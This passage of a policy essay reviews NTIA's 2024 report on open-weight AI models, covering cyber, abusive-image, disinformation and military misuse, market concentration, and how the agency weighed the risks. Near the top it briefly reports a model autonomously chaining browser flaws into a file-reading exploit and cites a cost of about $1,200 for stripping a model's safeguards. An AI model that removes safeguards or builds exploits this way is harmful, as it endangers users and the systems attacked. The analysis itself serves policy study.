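The third result is the hardest to reconcile with the British forecast of 2024. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. According to Vonk, removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200. That is more than six times the figure NTIA cited for Llama 2, but still a trivial amount for a criminal group.

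Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also ran the tests in isolated settings against purpose-built targets, so they show what the model can do but are not evidence of how anyone has used it. Still, the result does not depend on small differences in scores. An open-weight model that finds and combines new flaws with so little supervision is doing much of the work that the National Cyber Security Centre had expected would still require human experts.

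Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models require so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is somewhat reassuring about lone amateurs, but less so about states and organized criminals, whom the British center expected to benefit first.

Even people sympathetic to open models have begun to reconsider. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a burst of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. He saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. He was more cautious about counting the later theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has a long history of hacks and is a poor guide to new harm. Reports that emergency responders were under strain seemed to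 him a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet.

A surge in disclosed flaws does not by itself mean a surge in crime, because people can fix a flaw once it is disclosed. It is also very hard to tell how much open-weight models contribute to either. Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, so a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that people are not misusing open-weight models.

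### Abusive images

NTIA reached its firmest conclusion on AI-made child sexual abuse material and on sexual images of real people made without their consent. It found that open-weight models had increased the marginal risk over both closed models and existing technology, because they let people produce such material quickly and in large volumes.

A company that runs a closed image generator as a service can block prompts and restrict what its programming interface will produce, but nobody can do this for a model on a user's own computer. These controls are imperfect, as NTIA acknowledged. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. But after developers released open-weight image generators, researchers documented significant increases in both kinds of material.

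Much as in Kapoor and colleagues' comparison with Photoshop, the comparison with older technology depended on how much skill each required. Earlier artificial child abuse images had also been mostly unrealistic, for example in the style of Japanese animation. Open-weight generators and the "nudifying" apps built on them made realistic images possible at little or no cost. Many victims of non-consensual images had never shared a nude photograph. The volume of images caused a separate harm, because platform moderators and the police have to review child abuse reports one by one and could no longer keep up.

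The evidence on abusive images was stronger than the evidence on weapons because investigators could find the images and did not have to forecast the harm. A biological attack requires many difficult steps after the chatbot has answered, and the attacker may fail at any of them. An abusive image is harmful as soon as the model produces it, and spreading it takes almost no skill.

Still, the sources were uneven. NTIA cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues for the central claim of added risk, but noted that the paper made the argument specifically for non-consensual intimate images. It relied on researchers at Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material online, for evidence on that material. The Stanford researchers had also found that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 included known abuse images.

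The main difficulty was that NTIA was extrapolating from image generators too small to meet the size threshold. The extrapolation is reasonable, because a more capable generator is probably at least as useful to abusers.

Later work has given more reason to doubt one proposed remedy, labeling AI-made content. Tse and colleagues point out that the operator of a closed service can watermark or otherwise label everything it produces, but users of an open-weight model can run it without labels or remove any labeling built into the weights. Formal risk assessments have concentrated on other dangers. The four categories of systemic risk in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, do not include abusive images, even though the 2024 evidence was strongest for that misuse.

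### Disinformation and political deepfakes

NTIA found mixed evidence on disinformation. Open-weight models let more people produce it, and in more languages, but some researchers argued that the hard part had always been getting people to see false content, which open weights do little to make easier.

The agency first said that open-weight models had introduced a marginal risk to democracy through political deepfakes, then concluded that large open-weight models might not substantially increase it, because people could already make deepfakes with closed models. Its examples supported the conclusion. In January 2024, a closed voice-cloning model produced the fake voice of President Biden that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. Campaigners in India used open models to address voters by name, but at least some accounts after the election found that the feared confusion had not occurred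 and that the technology had helped politicians speak to people in the country's 22 official languages.

Tse and colleagues' point about labels applies here too. A rule requiring political content to carry an AI label would mostly bind people who use closed services or are willing to comply anyway.

### Military use by rival states

In 2024, many American open-weight models were better than most closed models from other countries. NTIA worried that "countries of concern" could build these models into military and intelligence systems, for example to recognize targets or coordinate drones. Those countries could do this on their own hardware, where the developers could not monitor them, and without the large purchases of chips that American export controls were meant to prevent. Commenters told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had already trained models using the design of Meta's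 Llama.

The known misuse by states, however, had involved closed models. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt hackers linked to several governments who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. NTIA inferred that adversaries might use closed models even when open-weight ones were available. But OpenAI concluded that it could stop the hackers only because they were using its service, and that they could have run the models themselves if the weights had been public.

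Both points are fair, but the case cannot show which kind of model hostile states prefer. OpenAI could catch these hackers because it could see what they typed. Nobody can do the same for a foreign ministry or an army running an open-weight model in its own data center, so the known cases would mostly involve closed models regardless of how often states used each kind. The known cases also concerned hacking, so they are weak evidence about target recognition or drones. NTIA concluded that the marginal risk in this area was unknown.

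The premise has since weakened. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the gap with the United States. Eight of the twelve open models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* come from Chinese companies. A rival state that wants an open-weight model for its army now has good ones that no American restriction could have kept from it, and American users are running models developed in China.

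## The evidence on market concentration

NTIA could cite an experiment on biological weapons and documented cases of abusive images as evidence of misuse risks, but its claims about competition rested on an economic argument, a few spending figures and many comments from companies and advocacy groups. Competition authorities in London, Paris and Washington made much the same argument. That argument suggests that open weights increase competition among products built on AI models but do little to change who can afford to build the models, which is a narrower benefit than advocates often claim.

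### Costly to train, cheap to copy

*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the chapter on markets in NTIA's report, compares AI models to books and television shows, where the first copy is expensive and further copies cost far less. GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million to train, according to a figure cited in the chapter. A firm with many customers can spread such a cost across them, then spend more on its next model, attract more customers with it and drive out rivals that cannot keep up.

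The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on training, and $5 a year on computing power for each user:

*average cost per user = ($100 million ÷ number of users) + $5*

| Users | Training cost per user | Computing power per user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $5 | $105 |
| 10 million | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| 100 million | $1 | $5 | $6 |
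| 1 billion | $0.10 | $5 | $5.10 |

A newcomer with a million users has to charge each of them $105 a year to break even. A company with 100 million users makes a profit at $7, and the newcomer can match that price only if its investors cover a loss of $98 per user each year until it grows.

The advantage of size shrinks as a firm grows, though. Growing from 100 million users to a billion saves only 90 cents per user, because by then most of the cost is computing power for answering requests. *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024), from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, notes that the marginal cost of generative AI is "not negligible", unlike that of many digital services. The economics therefore favor a few large firms over many small ones, but don't necessarily lead to a single winner. NTIA was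 right to write only of a risk of monopoly or oligopoly.

Large firms also have advantages that the formula leaves out. They can negotiate bulk deals for chips. Alphabet can train on data from YouTube, which it owns, and Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for its data, as the Autorité de la concurrence noted. A company that sells office software or runs a search engine can offer its model to millions of existing users.

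NTIA illustrated the gap between public and private resources by comparing Meta's spending on graphics chips with the proposed budget for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. In January 2023, the resource's planners requested $2.6 billion over six years. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on the chips in 2024, about 16 times the proposal's yearly average.

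NTIA calculated the $7 billion itself. It multiplied the 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta had announced it would have by the end of 2024 by an assumed price of $20,000 each. The result is the value of all the H100s Meta would own by then, including any it had bought earlier, rather than one year's spending. But the assumed price was low, and the headline of a news article that NTIA cited put the cost at up to $18 billion. The gap is very large on any of these figures. A comparison of budgets can show that universities cannot train what Meta trains, but it is not evidence that Meta lacks strong rivals.

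### More competition downstream, little change upstream

NTIA found that open weights were likely to make downstream markets (those for products built on the models) more competitive but unlikely to have much effect on the industry that trains advanced models. That industry is upstream, as are the markets for chips and cloud computing.

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that a start-up wants to offer a legal assistant to a million people. It downloads an open-weight model, spends $1 million adapting it and pays the same $5 to serve each user. Its average cost is $6, the same as that of the giant with 100 million users, because someone else paid to train the model. If the start-up then wants to train a better model than the one it downloaded, it has to spend the full $100 million and get its chips from the same few suppliers.

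Estimates from the time suggest that buying access to a model through a programming interface was a cheaper way into the market than using open weights. Ten months before NTIA reported, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, reviewed the sector in *AI Foundation Models* (2023) and quoted figures from the Boston Consulting Group. Building a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more. Fine-tuning an existing model on a company's own complex data cost $1 million to $10 million or more. A firm that bought access to someone else's model through a programming interface could adapt it to a related task for $10,000 to $100,000.

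A start-up on a small budget could therefore enter the market with a closed model. With open weights, it also kept control of its data, and no developer could cut off its access to the model. NTIA noted that the start-up could also move its copy of the model between cloud providers.

Open-weight models can also help businesses that never download one. The CMA pointed out that sorting customer reviews or writing product descriptions does not require the best model available. If a free model is good enough for such work, sellers of closed models have to keep their prices reasonable. This effect would disappear if most customers came to insist on the best performance, and the CMA did not reach a conclusion on whether they would.

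The Autorité de la concurrence had reached the same view as NTIA about training models a month earlier, and stated it more bluntly. It found that publishing weights can help competition in fine-tuning and running models, but does "little or nothing" for a company that wants to train its own.

Downstream companies still depend on upstream ones for the computers to run open models. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others told NTIA that open models would create competition only if companies could host them on a large scale, and that nothing required the main cloud providers to host them. In 2023, when Microsoft agreed to offer Meta's Llama 2 to its cloud customers, a reporter asked why it would support a competitor to OpenAI, in which it had invested billions. A spokesperson replied that a choice of models would help make Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". A free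 model can take business from a closed developer and still increase a cloud provider's sales.

Some commenters thought that open weights could also reduce this dependence on the cloud. Hugging Face noted that people had adapted open-weight models to run on a single graphics chip or even an ordinary processor, and the Center for Democracy and Technology observed that Mistral 7B could run on a laptop. However, the models that are easiest to run without the cloud are smaller than those NTIA was asked to assess. Mistral 7B has about 7 billion parameters, which is below the executive order's threshold.

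The report's executive summary omits the distinction between upstream and downstream. In it, NTIA wrote without qualification that open-weight models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", which is a broader claim than the chapter on markets supports. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, part of industry's 2026 campaign for open weights, goes further and says open-weight models create competition even in chips and cloud services.

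Published weights also let academics and nonprofits study large models that they could never train. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers, some of them at Google, wrote that they could not have done their work on harmful memorization in language models without the nonprofit EleutherAI. But the study needed EleutherAI's published training data as well as its weights. RAND told NTIA that some research needs only privileged access for vetted scientists. The added benefit of publishing weights, compared with granting such access, is therefore smaller than the total benefit to science. Publication may also give developers less reason to pay for expensive research, because they earn less if customers choose free models.

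### How openness can entrench a company

A market can contain hundreds of models and still depend on a few companies. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA's follow-up to the first review, cites a Stanford count of over 330 publicly known foundation models by March 2024. It also identifies more than 90 partnerships involving six companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. NTIA warned that open weights could give the impression of many competitors while a few firms still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

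In their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, which both NTIA and the CMA cited, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that a large company can strengthen its position by giving technology away. The free product becomes the standard as outside programmers build tools for it, and the company gets their improvements without paying. New engineers learn the company's tools before it hires them. Rivals that need to charge for similar technology lose customers.

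NTIA backed this up with an example from earlier AI tools. Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software that researchers use to build neural networks. In a 2021 article that NTIA quoted, the policy analyst Alex Engler argued that both companies gained influence this way, while free tools without a corporate sponsor, such as Caffe and Theano, seemed to be losing importance. This is suggestive, but researchers may also have moved to TensorFlow and PyTorch because those tools were better.

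A license can limit competition more directly. The CMA noted that Meta's license for Llama 2 excluded companies with over 700 million monthly users and limited the use of the model's output to improve other language models. The second restriction affects companies that might use Llama to build a rival model.

Companies can also stop publishing model weights. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told start-up founders to watch for "open-first, closed-later" strategies. She said that some firms use openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then close the product once users are locked in. She cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, which alleged that Facebook had let outside developers build apps that connected to it and later restricted those that challenged it.

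The comparison with Facebook is imperfect because Facebook could cut off apps that needed a live connection to its service, whereas a developer can't take back weights it has published. This makes a dangerous release impossible to undo, but it also protects a start-up that has built its business on those weights. The developer can still withhold the next version, and how much that hurts the start-up depends on how quickly models improve. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and the more capable Llama 3 nine months later, so a business limited to Llama 2 could have kept using it but would quickly have fallen behind.

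### Many products, one model

NTIA raised a related worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many products depend on one or a few models. If hundreds of employers screen job applicants with software built on the same model, an applicant the model misjudges may be rejected by all of them. If the employers used a variety of models, some would probably decide differently. A security flaw in the shared model would also expose all the products at once.

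Open weights add alternatives to the leading closed models, so they can reduce the risk of a monoculture. But NTIA acknowledged that a popular open-weight model could produce one too. This might be hard to see, because companies fine-tune the same base model and sell the results under different names. Counting products, or even models, would then overstate the variety.

### Arguments instead of measurements

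NTIA supported most of its findings on competition with quotations from comments on its review. It quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and the chipmaker Intel for the claim that open weights help newcomers compete. Others it quoted, such as RAND and CSET, had less to gain but mostly explained what open weights may do. RAND added that the outcome would depend on the price and performance of open models relative to closed ones, and on the cost of adapting and running them. NTIA did not estimate any of these.

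The agency also did not report market shares, prices before and after a major release, or the number of start-ups that had built on open weights because a closed developer turned them away. Such figures would have made it possible to test the claim about downstream markets. The agency admitted that how much open weights helped was "not fully clear" and called for further study of their effect on upstream and specialized markets.

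In place of such data, NTIA relied heavily on the history of open-source software. One study it cited found that this software had added trillions of dollars to the global economy. But a programmer with a laptop can write useful software, and thousands of volunteers can improve it line by line, while a frontier model cannot be trained that way. The analogy therefore works for people who build on a finished model, but much less well for people who want to make one. The same history can also be used to argue that openness does not prevent concentration, since NTIA observed that today's dominant technology companies rose to prominence during the open-source era.

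The downstream finding is still plausible, because companies that need an expensive input would benefit from a free, permanent copy of it. But it is uncertain how much they would benefit, and whether the next release would add much to the models they can already download.

### The competition authorities and misuse

Competition authorities had looked at many of the same issues, but most said less about misuse than NTIA did. Their job is to keep markets working, and they generally left safety to others.

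In its 2023 review, published ten months before NTIA's report, the CMA wrote that open models may be important for competition but may also raise safety concerns, for instance because criminals can use them to make scams more convincing. It added that regulation might be needed to find the right balance, but said a detailed assessment was beyond the scope of the review.

By April 2024 the CMA's emphasis had shifted. It repeated that safety was not directly within its remit, and said that both open and closed models carried risks that needed technical and policy remedies. But it would be concerned if the market stopped sustaining a range of models, including open ones, and people had less choice as a result. It also warned that burdensome rules could themselves reduce competition if only the largest firms could afford to comply. This is a real drawback of safety regulation, but it depends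 on how officials write the rules. A requirement that applies only to the most expensive models would affect few small firms. The CMA also saw a benefit in targeted safety rules, which could make customers more willing to trust new products.

The Autorité de la concurrence focused more strictly on competition. In the summary of its June 2024 opinion, the only risk it listed under open-source models was that their conditions of use could lock customers in.

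Staff in the FTC's technology office published a statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, on July 10, 2024. Like NTIA, they reasoned from the history of open-source software, and they expected open weights to encourage innovation, increase choice and reduce costs. Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's Balanced Approach Supporting Open Foundation Models While Tackling AI Misuse* says the commission also recognized benefits for privacy and auditing, and warned companies not to abuse temporary or partial openness.

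The statement also mentioned misuse such as spam and scams. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in a comment to the commission, *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), that the FTC should handle harms from open-weight models with its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. The group preferred this to SB 1047, a California bill that it thought would punish well-meaning developers for what others did with their models. The FTC's existing powers let it pursue companies that cheat consumers, but they are of little use against anonymous criminals or foreign intelligence services.

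Khan was the most direct about misuse. In her speech on July 25, five days before NTIA published its report, she called it a "serious risk" and cited voice cloning for fraud and nonconsensual sexual images, including of children. "This isn't speculation," she said. She still wanted a commitment to openness, and did not explain how much harm would be too much. Her examples match NTIA's strongest evidence on misuse, and she did not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure.

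The same month, the CMA, the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. The dangers that JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) cites from the statement are economic, such as a few firms controlling the essential inputs and established companies entrenching their power.

The authorities' broad agreement is some evidence, but they did not reach it independently, because they consulted many of the same companies. The French regulator, for example, heard from Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, which publishes open-weight models. The authorities also did not conclude that open weights do more good than harm overall, since most of them did not try to assess the harm.

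The American position has also become harder to find because the FTC later removed its staff statement from its website. The statement was one of at least three AI posts removed, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The removal does not refute the statement's reasoning, but it shows that a regulator can take down its published support for open weights when its leadership changes.

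### Cheaper training and the rise of Chinese developers

The market has changed a great deal since these reviews. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that training a large model no longer protects a company from competition, because open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones and keep getting cheaper to run. The paper is one author's argument rather than a study of market data, but it compiles useful figures on costs and investment.

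For years, training costs rose, which was broadly consistent with NTIA's argument. Grogan puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 and that of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 at about $500 million. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected a single training run to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. But in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could match OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and reportedly cost under $6 million to train.

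Grogan treats this roughly thousandfold gap as refuting the idea that only giant companies can train frontier models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because figures like DeepSeek's usually cover one training run and leave out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Amodei was also forecasting the cost of future leading models, whereas DeepSeek matched an existing one, which generally costs less than building a new leading model.

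Even so, cheap imitation can limit concentration, because a leader has less time to profit from its model or raise prices if several companies can reproduce it within months. NTIA did not foresee how many companies could do this. According to Grogan, most of the leading open-weight reasoning models by early 2026 came from Chinese institutions, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI (which makes GLM).

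Openness lowered the barrier upstream for DeepSeek, but probably more through published methods than through published weights. Grogan credits the company's low training cost to techniques that anyone could read about. For example, DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each piece of text, and the company trained it with less precise numbers to save computing power. Grogan's account fits the French regulator's finding that weights alone do little for a company that wants to train its own model.

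The rise of Chinese developers is also evidence against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument. In 2023, much of the work on open models used Meta's Llama, and Meta looked like the company most likely to dominate by releasing open models. Within three years, companies with no stake in Llama had taken the lead. Developers who work with open weights can evidently switch to a better model when one appears, though they might find it harder if one company's models stayed ahead for a decade.

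Open-weight models have not fully caught up with the best closed ones. In the hacking tests described earlier, GLM-5.3 came close to a closed model that, about five months before, Anthropic had decided not to release. That is a short delay, but a company that needs the best model today still has to choose among a few closed developers. For most everyday work, a model some months behind may be adequate, as the CMA suggested in 2023.

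Investors have continued to value developers of closed models highly despite competition from open weights. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, and at $380 billion in February 2026. Grogan considers such valuations inflated, because the companies that invest in AI developers also sell them computing power. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then spent money on Amazon's chips and cloud services. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, based partly on its own assumptions. Valuations are therefore poor evidence about the effect of open weights.

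This arrangement is more informative about the upstream markets. Amazon earns money from Anthropic's spending whether or not Anthropic ever makes a profit, and it can also earn money by hosting open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. The CMA had warned in 2024 that such partnerships could extend the power of already strong firms.

Falling prices do not necessarily weaken that power. As training gets cheaper and more companies share the same weights, running the models becomes the main expense, as Grogan himself argues. Each answer costs less, but people and businesses ask for far more of them. The advantage would then go to the same few companies that own large data centers and efficient chips, even though open weights had made the models widely available.

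Competition downstream also faces an obstacle that free models do not remove. A start-up can download an excellent model for free and still fail if every new phone comes with a competitor's assistant installed. MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026) summarizes a report by the French competition authority on AI assistants. The authority called for close attention to whether people can switch between AI services on their devices, how AI agents choose their responses, and large technology companies' investments in emerging firms.

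### From market share to political power

These reviews contain few measurements of markets and none of political power. A company with a large share of the AI market might use its wealth to lobby, refuse to serve people it disagrees with, or influence what millions of users read. But its market share does not show whether it does these things or whether a government could stop it.

The distinction matters because the developer of a closed model can set conditions even for a government, and the government can retaliate, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. According to Grogan, the White House and the Department of War had made clear that private companies would not decide how the government could use AI for national security. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

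Grogan concludes that open weights give a state more control, because a government with its own copy can use the model as it likes and no supplier can withdraw it. A democracy might welcome this, since it would not have to depend on a private company for its defense. But people in an authoritarian state would lose whatever protection a foreign company's refusal to help with surveillance had given them. The same model could also help dissidents there translate banned reports or organize without using a service that the government monitors. The effect on market concentration would be the same in all these cases.

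Equal access to weights also does not mean equal ability to use them. A group of activists may be able to run one copy of a model on rented hardware, while a state or a large company can run hundreds of thousands at once to watch people, write propaganda or search for security flaws. The upstream finding therefore applies to political power at least as much as to markets, because publishing weights does not distribute the chips and electricity that determine how much anyone can do with a model.

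## How misuse and concentration were weighed against each other

In its advice to the president, NTIA set out three policies, listed the advantages and drawbacks of each, and recommended the middle one. It did not determine whether misuse or leaving AI to a few companies was the greater danger. It based its recommendation mainly on a view of how a government should act while that is uncertain.

### The three options

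One option was for the government to restrict the weights of certain models by banning their publication, controlling their export, licensing the firms that receive them or making developers widen access in stages. The main advantages NTIA saw were that it would be harder to get models trained on biological data that could help someone make a weapon, and that rival states would have fewer American models to build on.

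The list of drawbacks to restricting weights was longer. Outsiders would find it harder to inspect advanced models, and research on safety and bias would slow. Investors and skilled staff might move to countries with looser rules. The risks would persist despite US restrictions if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, though NTIA cited the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for the opposite view. The agency expected narrow restrictions to have less severe drawbacks than broad ones.

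Another option was to evaluate models continuously and build the capacity to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts, let it target specific risks, and preserve the benefits of open weights in the meantime. But it would cost public money and burden companies, especially small ones, with disclosures that might expose trade secrets. If done badly, it could use up its budget without reducing the risks much. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

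The last option was to accept openness and leave industry and researchers to manage the risks, or to promote it through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least. It might also give small businesses better access to models and help universities regain some of the ground they have lost to companies in AI research. But officials would learn less about emerging dangers and have fewer ways to prepare for them. If a developer published a model with new biological or hacking abilities, anyone from a foreign government to an amateur could use it.

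NTIA recommended monitoring and left restriction as a later option. It also adopted part of the case for promoting open models, suggesting that the government could subsidize them while watching for risks. Few people who worried about misuse were asking for much stronger measures at the time. Even the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had warned about biological AI models, told NTIA that it was not yet proposing export controls on models, but wanted the government to have controls ready in case they were needed.

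### No common measure

NTIA wrote that even if it could perfectly predict how future models would perform, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". Deaths from an engineered virus, fake sexual images of teenagers and sales won by a start-up have no obvious common unit. The agency also pointed out that people disagree about which effects are harmful. It said policymakers facing deep uncertainty can state the values behind a decision and re-examine them regularly, but it did not state its own values.

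Each chapter of NTIA's report covers the risks and benefits of open weights for one subject, which made a comparison between misuse and market concentration less likely. Cyberattacks appear alongside cyber defense, and the danger that open models disguise a concentrated market appears alongside the help they give start-ups. A short overview mentions both misuse and control of the market by a few developers, but NTIA did not weigh one against the other.

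At the end of its review of the evidence, the agency listed the trade-offs it could not resolve, in the form of questions:

- How much do open weights lower the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons?
- Do they help safety research more than they add risks of misuse and loss of control?
- Do they help cyberattackers more than research on cyber defense?
- Do they enable more discrimination than they help researchers to correct?
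- How should all this count against the spread of abusive images?

None of these questions is about competition, market concentration or the concentration of power, although NTIA had devoted a chapter to competition.

NTIA's main text on the drawbacks of restriction discusses research, transparency, investment and foreign rivals, but again not competition. Competition comes up only in an endnote, which quotes Databricks listing it among the things a ban on open weights would endanger. NTIA did mention access for small businesses, but as an advantage of minimal government action.

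This omission probably did not change NTIA's advice in 2024, because the agency recommended against restriction even without counting the harm to competition. It matters more for later decisions, because an official who used NTIA's list to decide whether to restrict a dangerous model would leave out one of the main reasons people had given for publishing weights. The harm to competition may be moderate, since NTIA had found that open weights mostly help companies that build on finished models, but it can still decide a close case.

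### Two tests for a future restriction

NTIA gave two different descriptions of when the government should restrict weights. In its main recommendation, it kept restriction available for cases where the risks "sufficiently outweigh the benefits". Five pages later, it wrote that officials should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit".

Suppose officials estimate that publishing a model would cause $3 billion in expected harm a year and bring $2 billion in benefits. The risks outweigh the benefits by half. An official could call that margin sufficient, because the word covers any margin the government considers large enough, but it would be harder to call it substantial. The two phrases could therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

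The stricter wording also covers ways of reducing risk other than restricting weights, which in NTIA's account include better email filters and limits on the sale of physical materials. Read literally, it would require a larger excess of risk over benefit for the government to consider better email filters than to ban a model. NTIA is very unlikely to have intended this, and the difference may be loose drafting. It gave no number or example that would settle which test should apply.

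It was clearer about the burden of proof. It stated that restrictions should require "significant evidence of risk" because they would impose "substantial burdens" on people who develop and use open models. It set no similar standard of evidence for the benefits.

### How the default decided the result

NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict weights now or to rule out ever restricting them. This verdict is less even-handed than it sounds. Good evidence about current models could support a restriction today, but no evidence available in 2024 could have established that no future model would ever justify one. NTIA therefore gave up very little by declining to rule out future restrictions, while its decision not to call for restrictions now left developers free to publish.

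The same evidence could have supported the opposite policy, because when evidence is thin, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. An agency that started from caution could have written that the evidence was not sufficient to conclude either that publishing these weights was safe or that it would never be safe, and recommended keeping them private until there was more evidence.

NTIA started from American tradition, describing its path as one that follows "longstanding U.S. government policies supporting widespread access to digital technologies". That tradition is a legitimate reason to default to broad access, but it comes from experience with technologies such as the internet and is little help in predicting how dangerous the next model will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more explicit about the judgment involved. It says that for models too weak to be dangerous,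 the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but that this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

*Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. It proposes tiers of openness in which developers publish weights only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks. The rule's weakness is that nobody has agreed on what such evidence would look like. If the standard were impossible to meet, the tiers would amount to a ban, and the largest companies could best afford to try to meet it.

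*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to high standards of evidence for regulation in general. It argues that such standards lead governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s benefited from similar calls for more evidence. It says the first rules for AI should make companies and governments produce the evidence. NTIA partly agreed, recommending that audits of advanced models be encouraged and, where appropriate, required, but it differed on what developers may do while the evidence is being gathered.

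Some readers mistook NTIA's default position for its finding, and NTIA's own publicity encouraged this. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported that the agency had found that the weights should be public. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had argued for open models, praised NTIA for concluding that many of the arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence. That description is accurate, but it covers only half of what NTIA concluded.

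### A break-even example

A small calculation shows what a common measure would involve. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that publishing a model brings $2 billion a year in benefits that people would otherwise lose, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Restriction pays if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the benefits it sacrifices:

*break-even yearly chance = yearly benefits ÷ cost of a catastrophe = $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.2 percent*

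A restriction would therefore be worthwhile only if publishing the weights added at least a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe each year. If the catastrophe cost $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to 1 in 5,000. No experiment described so far can distinguish between risks this small.

The permanence of release doesn't change this calculation, because the risk and the benefits both continue every year and their ratio stays the same. Permanence matters when officials are unsure about the risk and expect to learn more.

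Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, or $10 billion in expected losses. Otherwise it adds none. The average added risk is 0.1 percent a year, only half the break-even figure, so release looks like the better choice. Now suppose that a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous. Over ten years, without discounting later years, the policies compare as follows:

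| Policy | Model is harmless (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanently | +$20 billion | −$80 billion | +$10 billion |
| Test for a year, then release only if harmless | +$18 billion | $0 | +$16.2 billion |
| Release now, recall after a year if dangerous | +$20 billion | −$8 billion | +$17.2 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | +$18 billion | −$72 billion | +$9 billion |

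Testing first is better than releasing the model at once only because developers cannot recall weights. With these numbers, a one-year delay is justified if the average yearly risk is at least about 1 in 4,100, roughly an eighth of the risk that the simple sum required. This advantage comes entirely from what officials learn during the year, so if they learn nothing, the delay only loses money.

Counting concentration also changes the result. Suppose officials decide that keeping AI out of the hands of a few companies is worth another $3 billion a year, raising the total benefit to $5 billion. The simple break-even chance rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200. In the ten-year comparison, immediate release is now worth $40 billion and testing first $40.5 billion, so the two are nearly tied. A government that ignored concentration would see a much stronger case for delay than there is.

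Restriction can also do permanent harm, because a few companies may become too powerful to challenge by the time a government lifts a ban. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) formally models release decisions and allows for lasting losses from both open release and controlled access, such as political capture when access stays under central control. However, the model's baseline assigns a permanent loss only to open weights, which favors controlled access unless that assumption is changed.

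Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across thousands of combinations of 13 inputs, each policy comes out best in some cases, and how often depends strongly on the input ranges chosen. A common measure would have made NTIA's assumptions visible and open to challenge, but it would not have produced an answer everyone had to accept.

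### Whether it is safe to wait

Some critics thought NTIA had chosen to do nothing until something went wrong. Richard Bird, a security executive quoted in Techopedia's *White House Says No Limits Needed for Open Source AI*, called making policy after bad things happen "just bad governance and poor leadership". The Centre for Future Generations argues that the absence of a catastrophe caused with an open-weight model so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly.

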